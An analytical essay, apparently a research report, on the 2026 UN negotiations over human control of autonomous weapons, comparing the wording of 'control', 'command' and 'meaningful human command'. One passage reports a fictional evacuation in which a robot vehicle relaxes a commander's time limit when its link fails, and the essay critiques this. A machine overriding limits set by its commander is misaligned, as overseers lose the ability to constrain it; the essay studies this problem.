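The December draft referred to a "responsible chain of command and control" among the measures for judgement and control, but to a "responsible chain of human command and control" in its section on accountability. This inconsistency continued into September. On 3 September, Nottingham University pointed out that the revised draft kept "human" in paragraph 43 but did not have it before "control" in paragraph 35 or before "command and control" in paragraph 37(a). The university recommended adding the word to paragraphs 35 and 37(a). When the chair asked about paragraph 43 later that day, no delegation objected to it.

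The United States had at first wanted the clause to appear only under accountability. On 1 September it agreed to include the clause among the measures of control if the text explained that the clause's purpose was to be the mechanism for applying the rules on attacks. The American proposal included the word "human", although the delegation rejected "human control". These positions are consistent if "command and control" is a military term for authority over forces and "human control" is a possible new rule about weapons.

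A chain of command can apply the law. If a lawyer warns that a weather station resembles a military radar, the brigade commander can order the drone crews to exclude that part of the valley from their search. But the chain can carry a bad decision just as efficiently. If nobody mentions the weather station, the crews may follow every order correctly and still send drones that attack it.

In the chair's draft, the chain-of-command clause included a human assessment of legal obligations. The US delegation thought this didn't follow from having a chain of command, and wanted a separate measure on assessing the weapon's anticipated effects, including civilian casualties. Israel and Russia wanted to cut everything in the clause except the reference to the chain of command. China objected to the word "responsible", which it considered subjective, but was willing to be flexible.

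Spain wanted the text to say only "chain of command", because an army doesn't have separate chains for command and control, and control is an inherent responsibility of the single chain. This matches US joint doctrine, which treats control as part of command. When the group discussed training on 2 September, Britain preferred the usual military phrase, "responsible chain of command and control", according to a United Nations transcript. It reasoned that measures of control may operate at different points in the chain, so everyone in it needs suitable training, especially those who operate the weapons.

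Other delegations linked the chain of command more closely to control over the weapon. Peru saw a close connection between the clause and the paragraphs on human judgment and control. Sri Lanka argued that a responsible chain of command requires real-time control. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) had insisted that such chains must always be human, and argued that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. The American interpretation, by contrast, allows a chain of command without live control of the weapon.

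The chair's text allowed a weapon's mission to change substantially if a human carried out or authorised the change. Belgium pointed out that this human might work for the manufacturer and have no part in the operation, so it proposed specifying a human who operates the system. Without that wording, an engineer at the company's office could approve a request from the drones to switch targets from radars to missile launchers, despite having no authority to order an attack.

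Belgium's wording would have kept the manufacturer out of the decision, but it might also have allowed a drone operator to change the target of a brigade commander's attack. In an army, the chain of command determines who may make such a change. The clauses on changing the mission and on the chain of command therefore need to work together, though many delegations discussed them separately.

### What the group adopted

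The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee and said it required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The report also specified how people exercise this control and judgment, listed measures for doing so, and required that people be able to understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances.

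Shortly before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and to require no constant direct control. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within a mission that a human had authorised.

Three days after the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) interpreted the report as affirming that "human control and judgment" are required for compliance with the law, which puts "human" back before "control". This reading had some basis, because the chair had included the sentence on human beings exercising control to balance the change in word order. Stop Killer Robots also thought the draft of 3 September still recognised control as something that humans exercise.

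These interpretations can coexist as long as automated functions carry out limits that people have set. If a commander gives the drones a tested time limit, Britain, the United States and Pakistan could all describe this as control exercised through a machine. The interpretations conflict when the commander learns something new and can't change the drones' behaviour. Türkiye's interpretation doesn't require constant direct control, but it leaves open whether the commander should have kept some way to intervene.

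Human Rights Watch welcomed the characterisation of the weapons and the restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law, but complained that states including Russia and the United States had weakened widely supported provisions. The final report no longer mentioned ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The 3 September draft had still included predictability, reliability and traceability, but not explainability.

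These losses affect control more than the position of the word "human" does. An officer who can't predict a weapon's behavior reasonably well will struggle to limit its effects. The requirement to understand the weapon's anticipated effects covers part of this problem, but gives testers less guidance than separate standards for reliability and predictability would have. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, so losing it also makes attacks harder to investigate.

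The new phrase brought the Geneva text closer to military usage, because "control" can now more easily include the staff work, procedures and software that carry out a commander's decision. This doesn't fit well with the claim that diplomats say "control" where soldiers say "command", since "judgment" is the closer equivalent of command in the adopted phrase. But the diplomats who wanted to keep "human" before "control" wanted people to be able to restrain the weapon, in addition to having a human commander.

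### Two more years

The GGE recommended to the Review Conference that the treaty's parties consider and endorse the elements in the report, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria thought the report fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. But it considered the elements a solid basis for negotiating a protocol, and argued that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Türkiye, by contrast, said before the report's adoption that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

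By the middle of the Review Conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They could not obtain a treaty mandate by consensus. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the parties agreed to continue the talks until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

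The wording will matter more in a binding protocol than in a political declaration. Under a declaration, each government could apply its own understanding of control and face mainly political criticism. Under a protocol, states and courts would have to interpret the words by their ordinary meaning, their context and the treaty's purpose. If the meaning remained ambiguous, they could consult the negotiating record, which includes both Pakistan's warning about machines controlling themselves and Finland's argument for letting them do so.

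Several states expected to revise the text before then. Norway said on 3 September that it would need debugging later, and Germany described it as a set of elements for negotiators to refine. Negotiators could put "human" back before "control", but this alone wouldn't settle the dispute between Ireland and Singapore. To settle it, the text would have to specify when people need to reassess an attack and how they must still be able to limit or stop the weapon at that point.

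## Would "meaningful human command" be a better standard?

Two proposals would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Both came from outside the Geneva talks, where delegates were arguing over which words "human" should describe. Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, introduced the term in a chapter on how commanders can take responsibility for machines they can't supervise. Hepworth and colleagues adopted it three years later but defined it differently, based on mission command.

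### Orders signed in advance

Devitt points out that nobody can follow each decision of a missile defence that fires within seconds, or stay alert for weeks while an underwater drone crosses an ocean at a few knots. One person also can't keep track of hundreds of robots at once. She therefore proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive", which governs a machine while people can't communicate with it or intervene.

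Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. These directives emerged in the 1970s as a way to refuse treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding or resuscitation. They carry more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them at length with medical experts. Devitt applies a similar test to officers. A commander who received only part of the relevant information hasn't freely agreed to the machine's future actions, and so can't be morally responsible for them.

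To prepare a directive, the commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others. They run the machine through simulated missions, slowing it down if it is fast and speeding it up if it is slow, so that people can follow its decisions. The directive describes the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions that suit it, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It also specifies which records the machine must keep for later review.

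The commander signs the directive before the operation. The directive separates the manufacturer's responsibility for the functions it designed from the commander's responsibility for the behaviour he or she authorised. Senior officers need at least a summary of the main decision points, and Devitt tentatively suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

Devitt considers whether the whole planning team should share the responsibility instead. Australia has considered a law that would make the software company liable for accidents that happen while a car drives itself. Devitt rejects this model for war, because other countries can judge whether an attack is legitimate only if specific people answer for it. A signature would also keep programmers and commanders from each assuming that the other group understands the weapon.

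The main reason for doubt also comes from medicine, where Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation covers every possibility. She replies that armies can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that the machine won't change its mind about the agreement.

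This reply deals with the machine's behaviour but not the enemy's. Under a directive, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios its commander approved. Devitt describes how an enemy could put out cardboard wheels to make a sensor report, with 95% confidence, a truck that isn't there. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, in which a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. A directive that lists many actions in advance could be just as brittle, so it needs a clear instruction for situations that match none of its scenarios.

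Despite its name, Devitt's proposal is mostly a method of indirect control. She expects it to contribute to a fuller account of meaningful human control (MHC), but leaves the legal requirements, prohibitions and operational limits to whoever writes each directive. A commander could sign one directive allowing a ten-minute search of an empty valley and another allowing a week-long search of a province.

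### A machine that follows intent

Mission command goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. The commander tells subordinates what to achieve, sets the limits and the acceptable risk, and then monitors progress. Australian doctrine gives subordinates a duty, not just permission, to use their initiative to achieve the result. NATO has adopted mission command as its overall philosophy of command, although Western armies apply it in quite different ways.

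Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines as subordinates of this kind. A machine would act autonomously within a human commander's intent, and could divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines. They call this "human command, AI-supported control".

Their example is a fictional evacuation. A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences make an air rescue too dangerous, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle and explains the mission to it aloud. The vehicle offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered route, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and prioritises concealment over speed. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

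On the way, the vehicle slows to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour because its software can relax a specific limit when the link fails and the commander's wider intent requires it. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

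The detour makes sense. On a 40-minute drive, the limit would allow two extra minutes and the detour would add 2 minutes and 48 seconds, so waiting for a reply could easily take longer than the 48 seconds in dispute. In a weapon, however, the same behaviour would be alarming, because the machine would gain freedom just when nobody could supervise it. The Pentagon's directive instead requires a weapon that can't keep to its limits to stop or request human input.

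### Which principles can a machine meet?

Robert Bunker, a security scholar, had already rated machines against the principles of mission command. According to the abstract in Small Wars Journal (*Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, 2020), he considered mission command "solely meant for human-to-human C2", since machines don't feel fear or camaraderie or understand honour or self-sacrifice. His publisher, the Association of the US Army, reports that he wanted a full review of how the doctrine would work with machines (AUSA). Hepworth and colleagues raised his ratings.

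| Principle | What it means among soldiers | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Can a machine meet it? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in one another, based on competence | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Everyone understands the problem that the force has to solve | Yes and no | Yes, in the sense of "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Subordinates know the purpose, method and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
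| Mission orders | Orders say what to achieve, not how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates act independently to reach the end state | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Commanders weigh the risks of acting and of not acting, then decide | Yes | Yes |

The higher ratings rest partly on recent advances in AI and partly on the evacuation story, which Hepworth and colleagues made up. The story shows why a vehicle that understood its orders would be useful, but not that any vehicle does understand them. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that nobody has yet defined what it would mean for the machine. Current AI may well be able to follow complicated spoken orders, but a "yes" in this table should depend on tests in which the orders are incomplete or the situation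 changes.

The rating for risk acceptance also needs some care, because a machine can calculate risks and act on the result but has nothing to lose. In the story, the wounded soldier bears the risk of the detour, and the commander has to answer for it.

Hepworth and colleagues decided against the phrase "meaningful human command and control" because they thought it would confuse soldiers and robotics researchers. Soldiers could take the longer phrase to mean that humans must do all the coordinating. But leaving out "control" removes the word that covers information, limits and feedback, which a commander needs to use authority well.

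### Does control conflict with autonomy?

Hepworth and colleagues mainly argue that control inherently conflicts with autonomy. They define MHC as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. This supervision fails when an enemy jams the radio link, and the link itself gives the enemy another target. Supervision can also slow a fast machine to the speed of the person watching it. These are good objections to a standard of constant supervision.

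However, few of the leading definitions of MHC demand constant supervision. Horowitz and Scharre don't require a weapon to be recallable, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require anyone to watch it work. The control over effects that the ICRC calls for can come partly from limits set in advance. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* proposes looking for human judgment throughout a weapon's life cycle, including its development. The 2014 standards of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control come closest to what Hepworth and colleagues criticise.

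Hepworth and colleagues' own literature survey also supports this view. They identify four elements common to definitions of MHC, and only one, a way to intervene in time, depends on a live link. If jamming makes intervention impossible, armies can still provide training, testing and accountability, but they may need stricter limits to compensate.

A person can also control some aspects of a task while a machine handles others autonomously. In the evacuation, the vehicle steers itself and chooses its speed, and the commander controls the route, the acceptable risk of detection and the permitted delay. Hepworth and colleagues even write that the commander gives the vehicle "key control measures", the US Army's term for such limits.

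Roff and Moyes's view of human control still conflicts with mission command over what a machine may do when it meets something unexpected. They want a new human order before a weapon moves on to another attack, but mission command encourages subordinates to seize opportunities that their orders didn't mention. If a weapon found a more valuable target outside its assigned area, Roff and Moyes would have it wait for a human decision, while a machine with disciplined initiative might attack because doing so served the commander's intent. The bounds that Hepworth and colleagues want could prevent such an attack, but only if they hold when the link fails, and in their own story one of them doesn't.

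### Trust, punishment and refusal

Mutual trust gets a "no" in both columns of ratings, which is awkward for a proposal based on mission command because Australian doctrine treats trust between commanders and subordinates as necessary for initiative. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can develop confidence in a machine that has passed its tests, and that one-way trust may be enough within defined bounds if the machine is reliable and humans keep overseeing it.

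This is a fair answer for tasks that resemble the tests. But a commander who trusts a lieutenant expects sensible behaviour even in situations neither has imagined, because they share training, experience and a stake in the result. Mission command relies most on this trust when orders don't cover the situation, which is also when earlier tests are least useful for predicting what a machine will do.

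A lieutenant who abuses the commander's trust can lose rank or go to prison, but neither punishment means anything to a machine. Devitt avoids this problem by never treating the machine as responsible. The commander who signed the directive answers for the machine's actions, as long as he or she had good information and a free choice. Hepworth and colleagues instead want to make the military unit accountable through shared controls and norms. Their solution is weaker because criminal courts try individuals, although a unit can investigate and improve its procedures. If everyone in the unit followed the procedures and the machine still hit a hospital, it would be unclear who should answer.

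Hepworth and colleagues also want robots to have the equivalent of a rank, to show which missions they suit and where they fit in the flow of information. They say this isn't meant to make robots seem human, but it might have that effect. In their own example, a supply vehicle keeps following a platoon's sergeant because of a software quirk, and the soldiers think it has bonded with the sergeant. Soldiers who believed a robot was loyal might check its work less carefully.

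Subordinates must also refuse plainly unlawful orders. Devitt sees an advantage in a machine that can't deviate from the actions its commander authorised, but it will also carry out an unlawful directive. Hepworth and colleagues come closest to an answer by proposing to build legal and ethical constraints into the machine's decisions. Software could reject any order to strike a hospital on a protected list, for example. It would have more trouble with an order that is unlawful only because of the circumstances, such as one to attack a real radar when a crowd has gathered beside it.

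The soldiers who pass on orders and launch weapons can still refuse, but command systems with more AI may need fewer of them. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, expect a smaller headquarters staff to make decisions easier to trace to a person. But a smaller staff would also leave fewer people who could notice that an order is unlawful and object.

### Could the new name lower the standard?

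The proposal by Hepworth and colleagues contains many safeguards. The vehicle in the story went through months of training, evaluation and certification before the battle. It confirms its orders, reports its progress and keeps a log. A treaty or policy could adopt the phrase "meaningful human command" without requiring any of these safeguards. A government could then claim to meet the standard by pointing to an officer with authority and responsibility, which nearly every army already has.

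Their first design requirement adds to this concern by describing more autonomy as a necessary condition for meaningful human command, because a robot that can perform only a few actions isn't much use to a commander. That is reasonable advice for engineers, but a strange condition for a standard meant to limit what machines do. A simple weapon that strikes one approved target within one minute would fit mission command poorly, yet a human would have more control over it than over a machine that interprets a broad mission.

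The word "meaningful" does exclude command in name only, as supporters of the new term could reply, but they would still have to explain what makes command meaningful. Madison and colleagues discuss the 2015 American bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The attackers mistook the hospital for a Taliban target because of inadequate intelligence and poor communication, and they didn't positively identify it before the strike. The forces had human commanders. To explain why their command wasn't meaningful, supporters would have to mention the missing information and the failure to verify the target, which standard accounts of MHC already cover.

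"Meaningful human command" is therefore more useful for training officers than for writing a treaty. It reminds them that they must give a capable machine a purpose and limits, and that they remain responsible after they send it out. As a replacement for MHC, it would put the most emphasis on what armies already accept.

### Applying MHC to headquarters and teams

Madison and colleagues instead keep MHC and apply it to the whole command and control system, because software that recommends plans can weaken human oversight long before anyone fires a weapon. They take six characteristics from Boutin and Woodcock's work and look for each in current US Army practice.

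Commanders and staff have to understand how the system works. Before an operation, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in a confirmation briefing. In a later back briefing, they explain how they will carry out their part, including routes, risks and timing. Reports and shared maps let people monitor the operation, and exercises against a live opponent test whether the headquarters works. Orders define objectives and restrictions. Lawyers review the rules of engagement, and legal training prepares staff to apply them.

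Madison and colleagues think these practices give commanders an acceptable, though not absolute, level of MHC. They also show how the practices can fail. In the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, American units relied on radio instead of face-to-face briefings, and an A-10 attacked Marines by mistake. No autonomous weapon was involved, so the example shows that MHC can be used to identify weaknesses in human organisations as well as in machines.

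AI could make the briefings less informative. A commander who doubts a captain's plan can ask for the reasoning, but an AI system's reasoning may be hard to inspect. The vehicle in the evacuation story gives a back brief that confirms its mission, route and main constraints. A better back brief would also cover what the vehicle will do if the track is blocked and the radio fails, since repeating an order correctly doesn't show how a machine will handle exceptions to it.

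In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO apply MHC to teams of soldiers and robots. They argue that MHC develops over time as several people and machines interact. In their account, people must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship chosen by the crew that launched it.

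People can make these decisions in advance, when they have time to think, or during the operation, when they know more about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe reusable ways of dividing the work, which they call team design patterns. In one, a surveillance drone flies low on its own until a human operator sees civilians below and decides whether to send it higher to protect their privacy. In another, the human forbids low flight over civilians before take-off, and the drone operates under that rule during the mission. A third combines decisions made beforehand with a human decision at the last moment.

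The team tested an early design with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, accompanied by a robot dog. Some soldiers considered MHC important but didn't want to approve many of the robot's actions, because this would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The trial was small and involved no weapons, but it suggests that soldiers can want MHC without wanting constant supervision. They lacked information about the robot, and renaming the standard "command" wouldn't provide it.

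Under this approach, it is hard to distinguish making a moral decision from carrying one out. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed boat ordered to neutralise any vessel it classifies as a threat. A human gave the order, but the boat has some freedom to interpret "threat". They conclude that only expert judgment can settle such cases.

By their definition, the detour in the evacuation story was a moral decision, because it affected the wounded soldier's chances and the risk of detection. The commander could have made that decision in advance by adding to the order, "If you can't reach me, you may take up to 10% longer." The vehicle would then have taken the same detour on a human's authority, without overriding a limit. The sentence would fit in one of Devitt's directives or in a mission order. For a weapon searching for targets, it would usually be safer to order it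 to stop if it can't reach the commander.

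## How much of the disagreement is only about words?

Removing the words "control" and "command" from the main disputes in Geneva narrows each dispute but resolves none of them. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what an expression means. He begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel until they separate two meanings of "go round". He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

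### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers calls his test for verbal disputes the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the suspect word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence was part of that dispute if reasonable people who agreed on whether it was true would also agree on the original question. If the sides find such a sentence, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal. If the new sentence contains another word they might understand differently, they stop using that word too and try again. The test can fail for a few very basic concepts, because there may be no other words for stating the disagreement.

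Suppose a brother and sister disagree about whether their elderly father "lives alone". He has his own flat in a building where a nurse answers an alarm bell. If they stop using the word "alone", they may find that they agree on everything, including that nobody else sleeps in the flat and that the nurse arrives within five minutes. In that case the dispute was verbal. But if the sister doubts that the nurse would hear the bell at night, they disagree about a fact. Arguing about "alone" would hide that disagreement, which they should settle by ringing the bell.

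Verbal disputes can still have consequences. If the city gives a tax discount to people who live alone, the father's bill depends on the definition. Chalmers makes the same point about laws and contracts, and about words such as "torture" that carry a moral judgment. The meaning of "control" would therefore matter in a treaty even if everyone agreed about the weapons.

Whether a dispute is only about words also depends on who is having it. The two experts who disagree about who controls the drones in the valley accept the same facts. If they also agree on what armies should be allowed to do, they disagree only about the word "control". Delegations in Geneva are writing rules for future attacks, so they can agree on every fact about the valley and still want different rules.

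### Must a person be able to stop an attack under way?

Without the banned words, the question is whether an army may launch a weapon that nobody will be able to call back.

Part of this dispute was about words. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September 2026, Singapore read the Irish proposal as requiring constant human control, while Norway did not. On Norway's reading, both could accept an air-defence system that fires without a human approving each shot.

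They could still disagree about weapons that search for hours, and other delegations do. Sri Lanka wants real-time supervision, while the United States would require a way to cancel an engagement only where feasible. The American delegation took its model for switching weapons off from the CCW's protocol on mines and booby traps. A weapon would neutralise itself, where feasible, once it no longer served the military purpose it was activated for. This measure alone wouldn't help if refugees entered the valley, because the drones would still be serving their purpose.

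China pointed out that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose contact, and suggested building in such functions during development. That would make the forty drones safer, but it would also let an enemy defeat them with a jammer. The remaining disagreement is about how much military advantage to give up for the ability to stop an attack, and no definition of "control" can settle that.

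### May one assessment cover many strikes?

Delegates often ask whether a person must assess each attack, but "attack" is another word to ban. If the forty drones search a province for a week and make one strike each, an officer could count one attack for the whole operation, seven for the days or forty for the strikes. Under a rule of one assessment per attack, the number of assessments required would depend on how the officer counted. It is clearer to ask how many strikes, over what time and area, may follow from a single assessment.

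For a ten-minute attack, Israel and Norway may disagree less than their wording suggests, since Norway accepted that an assessment before launch can be enough in some cases. They differ more over what should happen when circumstances change.

Israel also proposed replacing the chair's rule that a human must carry out or authorise any substantial change to a weapon's mission. Its version would have prohibited only changes that violate humanitarian law, because software can make lawful changes within limits that people have already set. Under the Israeli wording, the drones could switch from radars to missile launchers without a human's authorisation, as long as the new strikes were lawful. This disagreement is about what software may decide, and it can be stated without the words "control" or "command".

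### Who answers for an unforeseen result?

Much of this dispute comes from the word "responsible". Chalmers recommends replacing a word that has competing definitions with numbered versions, a method he calls the subscript gambit. Commanders could be responsible₁, meaning that they must explain the attack to superiors who may dismiss them, or responsible₂, meaning that they could be convicted of a crime. A state could be responsible₃, meaning that it owes reparations.

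Suppose the drones have passed all their tests but destroy a weather station and kill two technicians because of an unknown software fault. A commander is responsible₁ under any normal chain of command, and no delegation proposed holding the drones responsible in any sense. Pakistan, Ukraine and Australia all mentioned state responsibility as part of the relevant law, so responsibility₃ isn't especially controversial either.

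Delegations also seem to agree that courts shouldn't judge a commander with hindsight. Singapore noted that the law concerns expected effects and doesn't demand perfect prediction. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Ukraine mentioned the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied. By these standards, a careful commander who couldn't have known about the fault probably committed no crime.

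They still disagree about whether it is acceptable for nobody to be responsible₂. Panama and Sri Lanka want human control partly so that courts can attribute a war crime to someone. A critic could answer that wars already cause fatal accidents without anyone committing a crime, such as when a bomb's guidance fails. That answer is reasonable for rare faults, but weaker if armies choose weapons whose faults are common and hard to predict, because the decision to accept so much uncertainty is then itself open to blame. The practical question is how much uncertainty a commander may accept before launch.

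### Does existing law already require all this?

Chalmers points out that people sometimes agree on a sentence only because they understand it differently, and the test reveals a hidden disagreement of this kind here. The Red Cross, Israel and Australia all deny that they are describing a new legal rule, but they don't all mean the same thing. The Red Cross means that existing law already obliges attackers to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects. Australia means that control and human judgment are ways of complying with the law, not a separate obligation, and Israel similarly calls them possible means of compliance.

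The Red Cross and Australia differ on whether an army may ever use an autonomous weapon without limits on the time and area of its operation. The Red Cross considers such limits part of a minimum for all autonomous weapons, although it doesn't specify a number of hours or square kilometres. Australia couldn't support wording that required the listed measures in all circumstances. When both sides say "no new rule", they therefore partly agree only in words, since one takes the measures to be compulsory and the other takes them to be optional.

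The ICRC (2026) argued in its August working paper that requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability help implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If this is right, leaving those words out of the final report removed useful guidance, but the ban still binds armies.

One Red Cross request clearly goes beyond existing law. The Red Cross wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but the law also permits attacks on objects that are military by use, such as a school that soldiers have turned into a barracks. Sri Lanka, too, wanted specific binding rules to complement existing law. States have to decide whether to add such rules, although courts could eventually decide what the present law requires.

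### Is vagueness useful?

Diplomats sometimes practise constructive ambiguity, which means deliberately choosing words that each side can interpret in its own way. This lets them agree on a text and postpone a dispute that would otherwise block it.

The mandate from the November 2026 Review Conference shows how this can happen. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, a new draft mentioned a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what that was. Overnight, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was removed. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, the delegates had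 dropped the references to binding provisions and to prohibitions, and had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the word. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the result "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. This ambiguity kept the talks going, but Løvold notes that Russia and the United States can each still veto binding rules. The ambiguity was constructive only if the next two years produce something that a refusal in November would have prevented.

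Ukraine applied similar reasoning to "control" and "judgment" on 1 September. Its delegate said that the terms weren't fully defined and that this could be a deliberate strategy, as long as states knew what they were doing. But the delegate warned that some actors could exploit the missing definitions to violate humanitarian law. Ukraine therefore wanted to keep criteria in the text, including a determination that an attack will comply with the law, based on its anticipated effects.

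This is a sensible compromise, because negotiators can leave a term undefined and still say what an officer must do. Without such criteria, an undefined term favours states that want few restrictions. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria warns of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia wanted states to choose their own forms of control, and an undefined term gives it much of what it asked for at that meeting without any other state having to agree.

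Holland Michel (2026) argues in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that vagueness can also hide dangers. He accepts "human" and "control" but objects to "meaningful". Some people think "meaningful human control" requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer can provide some of that control by writing targeting code years earlier. He also finds the term too passive, because an army can install a stop button and appoint a responsible officer without requiring anyone to pay attention during an attack.

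Holland Michel proposes "mindful human control", in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. Users would also monitor their own state of mind, including tiredness, stress and bias. A weapon's interface could require them to check whether another source shows civilians before they approve a strike. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive or trusted the AI uncritically.

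Even without the words "meaningful" and "mindful", there is a substantive proposal that people should have to think about an attack as well as have the power to stop it. This requirement would have helped with the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender recommended. It would help less with weapons that must react within seconds, and even an attentive commander can't recall drones over a jammed radio.

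Holland Michel's explanation for the deadlock is less convincing. He blames much of it on the word "meaningful", but the Geneva draft had dropped that word by December 2025, months before his article appeared. States kept disagreeing about limits, human intervention and binding rules, so the word can't have been the main obstacle.

### Has the mismatch itself caused confusion?

There is little direct evidence that confusion over terms has delayed the talks. Kakko wrote in 2022 that terminological debates had stalled them, and argued that the rival terms meant essentially the same thing. But Kakko didn't measure how much delay the terms had caused, or show that delegations would have reached agreement if the terms had been better defined. Kakko also reports that Russia accused supporters of "meaningful human control" of politicising the discussion, and that in 2021 the United States wanted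 to replace "human control" with "responsible governance". Both governments could have understood the term well and objected because they disliked where it might lead.

The clearest mistake is Kakko's own misreading of "human command and control" in the 2019 principles. The mismatch caused this misreading, but it is a single error by one author and didn't affect the negotiations.

The September debate offers weaker evidence. Pakistan feared that readers would think a machine could control itself, and Finland then spoke of a weapon's "self-control". Israel found it confusing to combine the chain of command with an assessment of legal and ethical considerations. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Clarifying a word therefore removed at least one objection, though that objection was about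 whether control must be human, not about what soldiers mean by command.

Other exchanges suggest that delegations understood one another. Israel specified which interpretation of "human judgment and control" it wanted to avoid, and Pakistan stated precisely how its position still differed from that of the United States.

Confusion may be more common among people who weren't at the negotiations, such as officers, engineers and journalists. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security warned of the same problem with another phrase in the text, "international law, in particular IHL". Researchers could test for this confusion by describing the same attacks to officers and diplomats and asking which ones a rule on "human control" would allow. Other officers and diplomats would judge those attacks under a rule that specified who must know what, and who must be able to stop the weapon. If the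 two professions disagreed much less under the second rule, the word "control" would be causing some of the disagreement.
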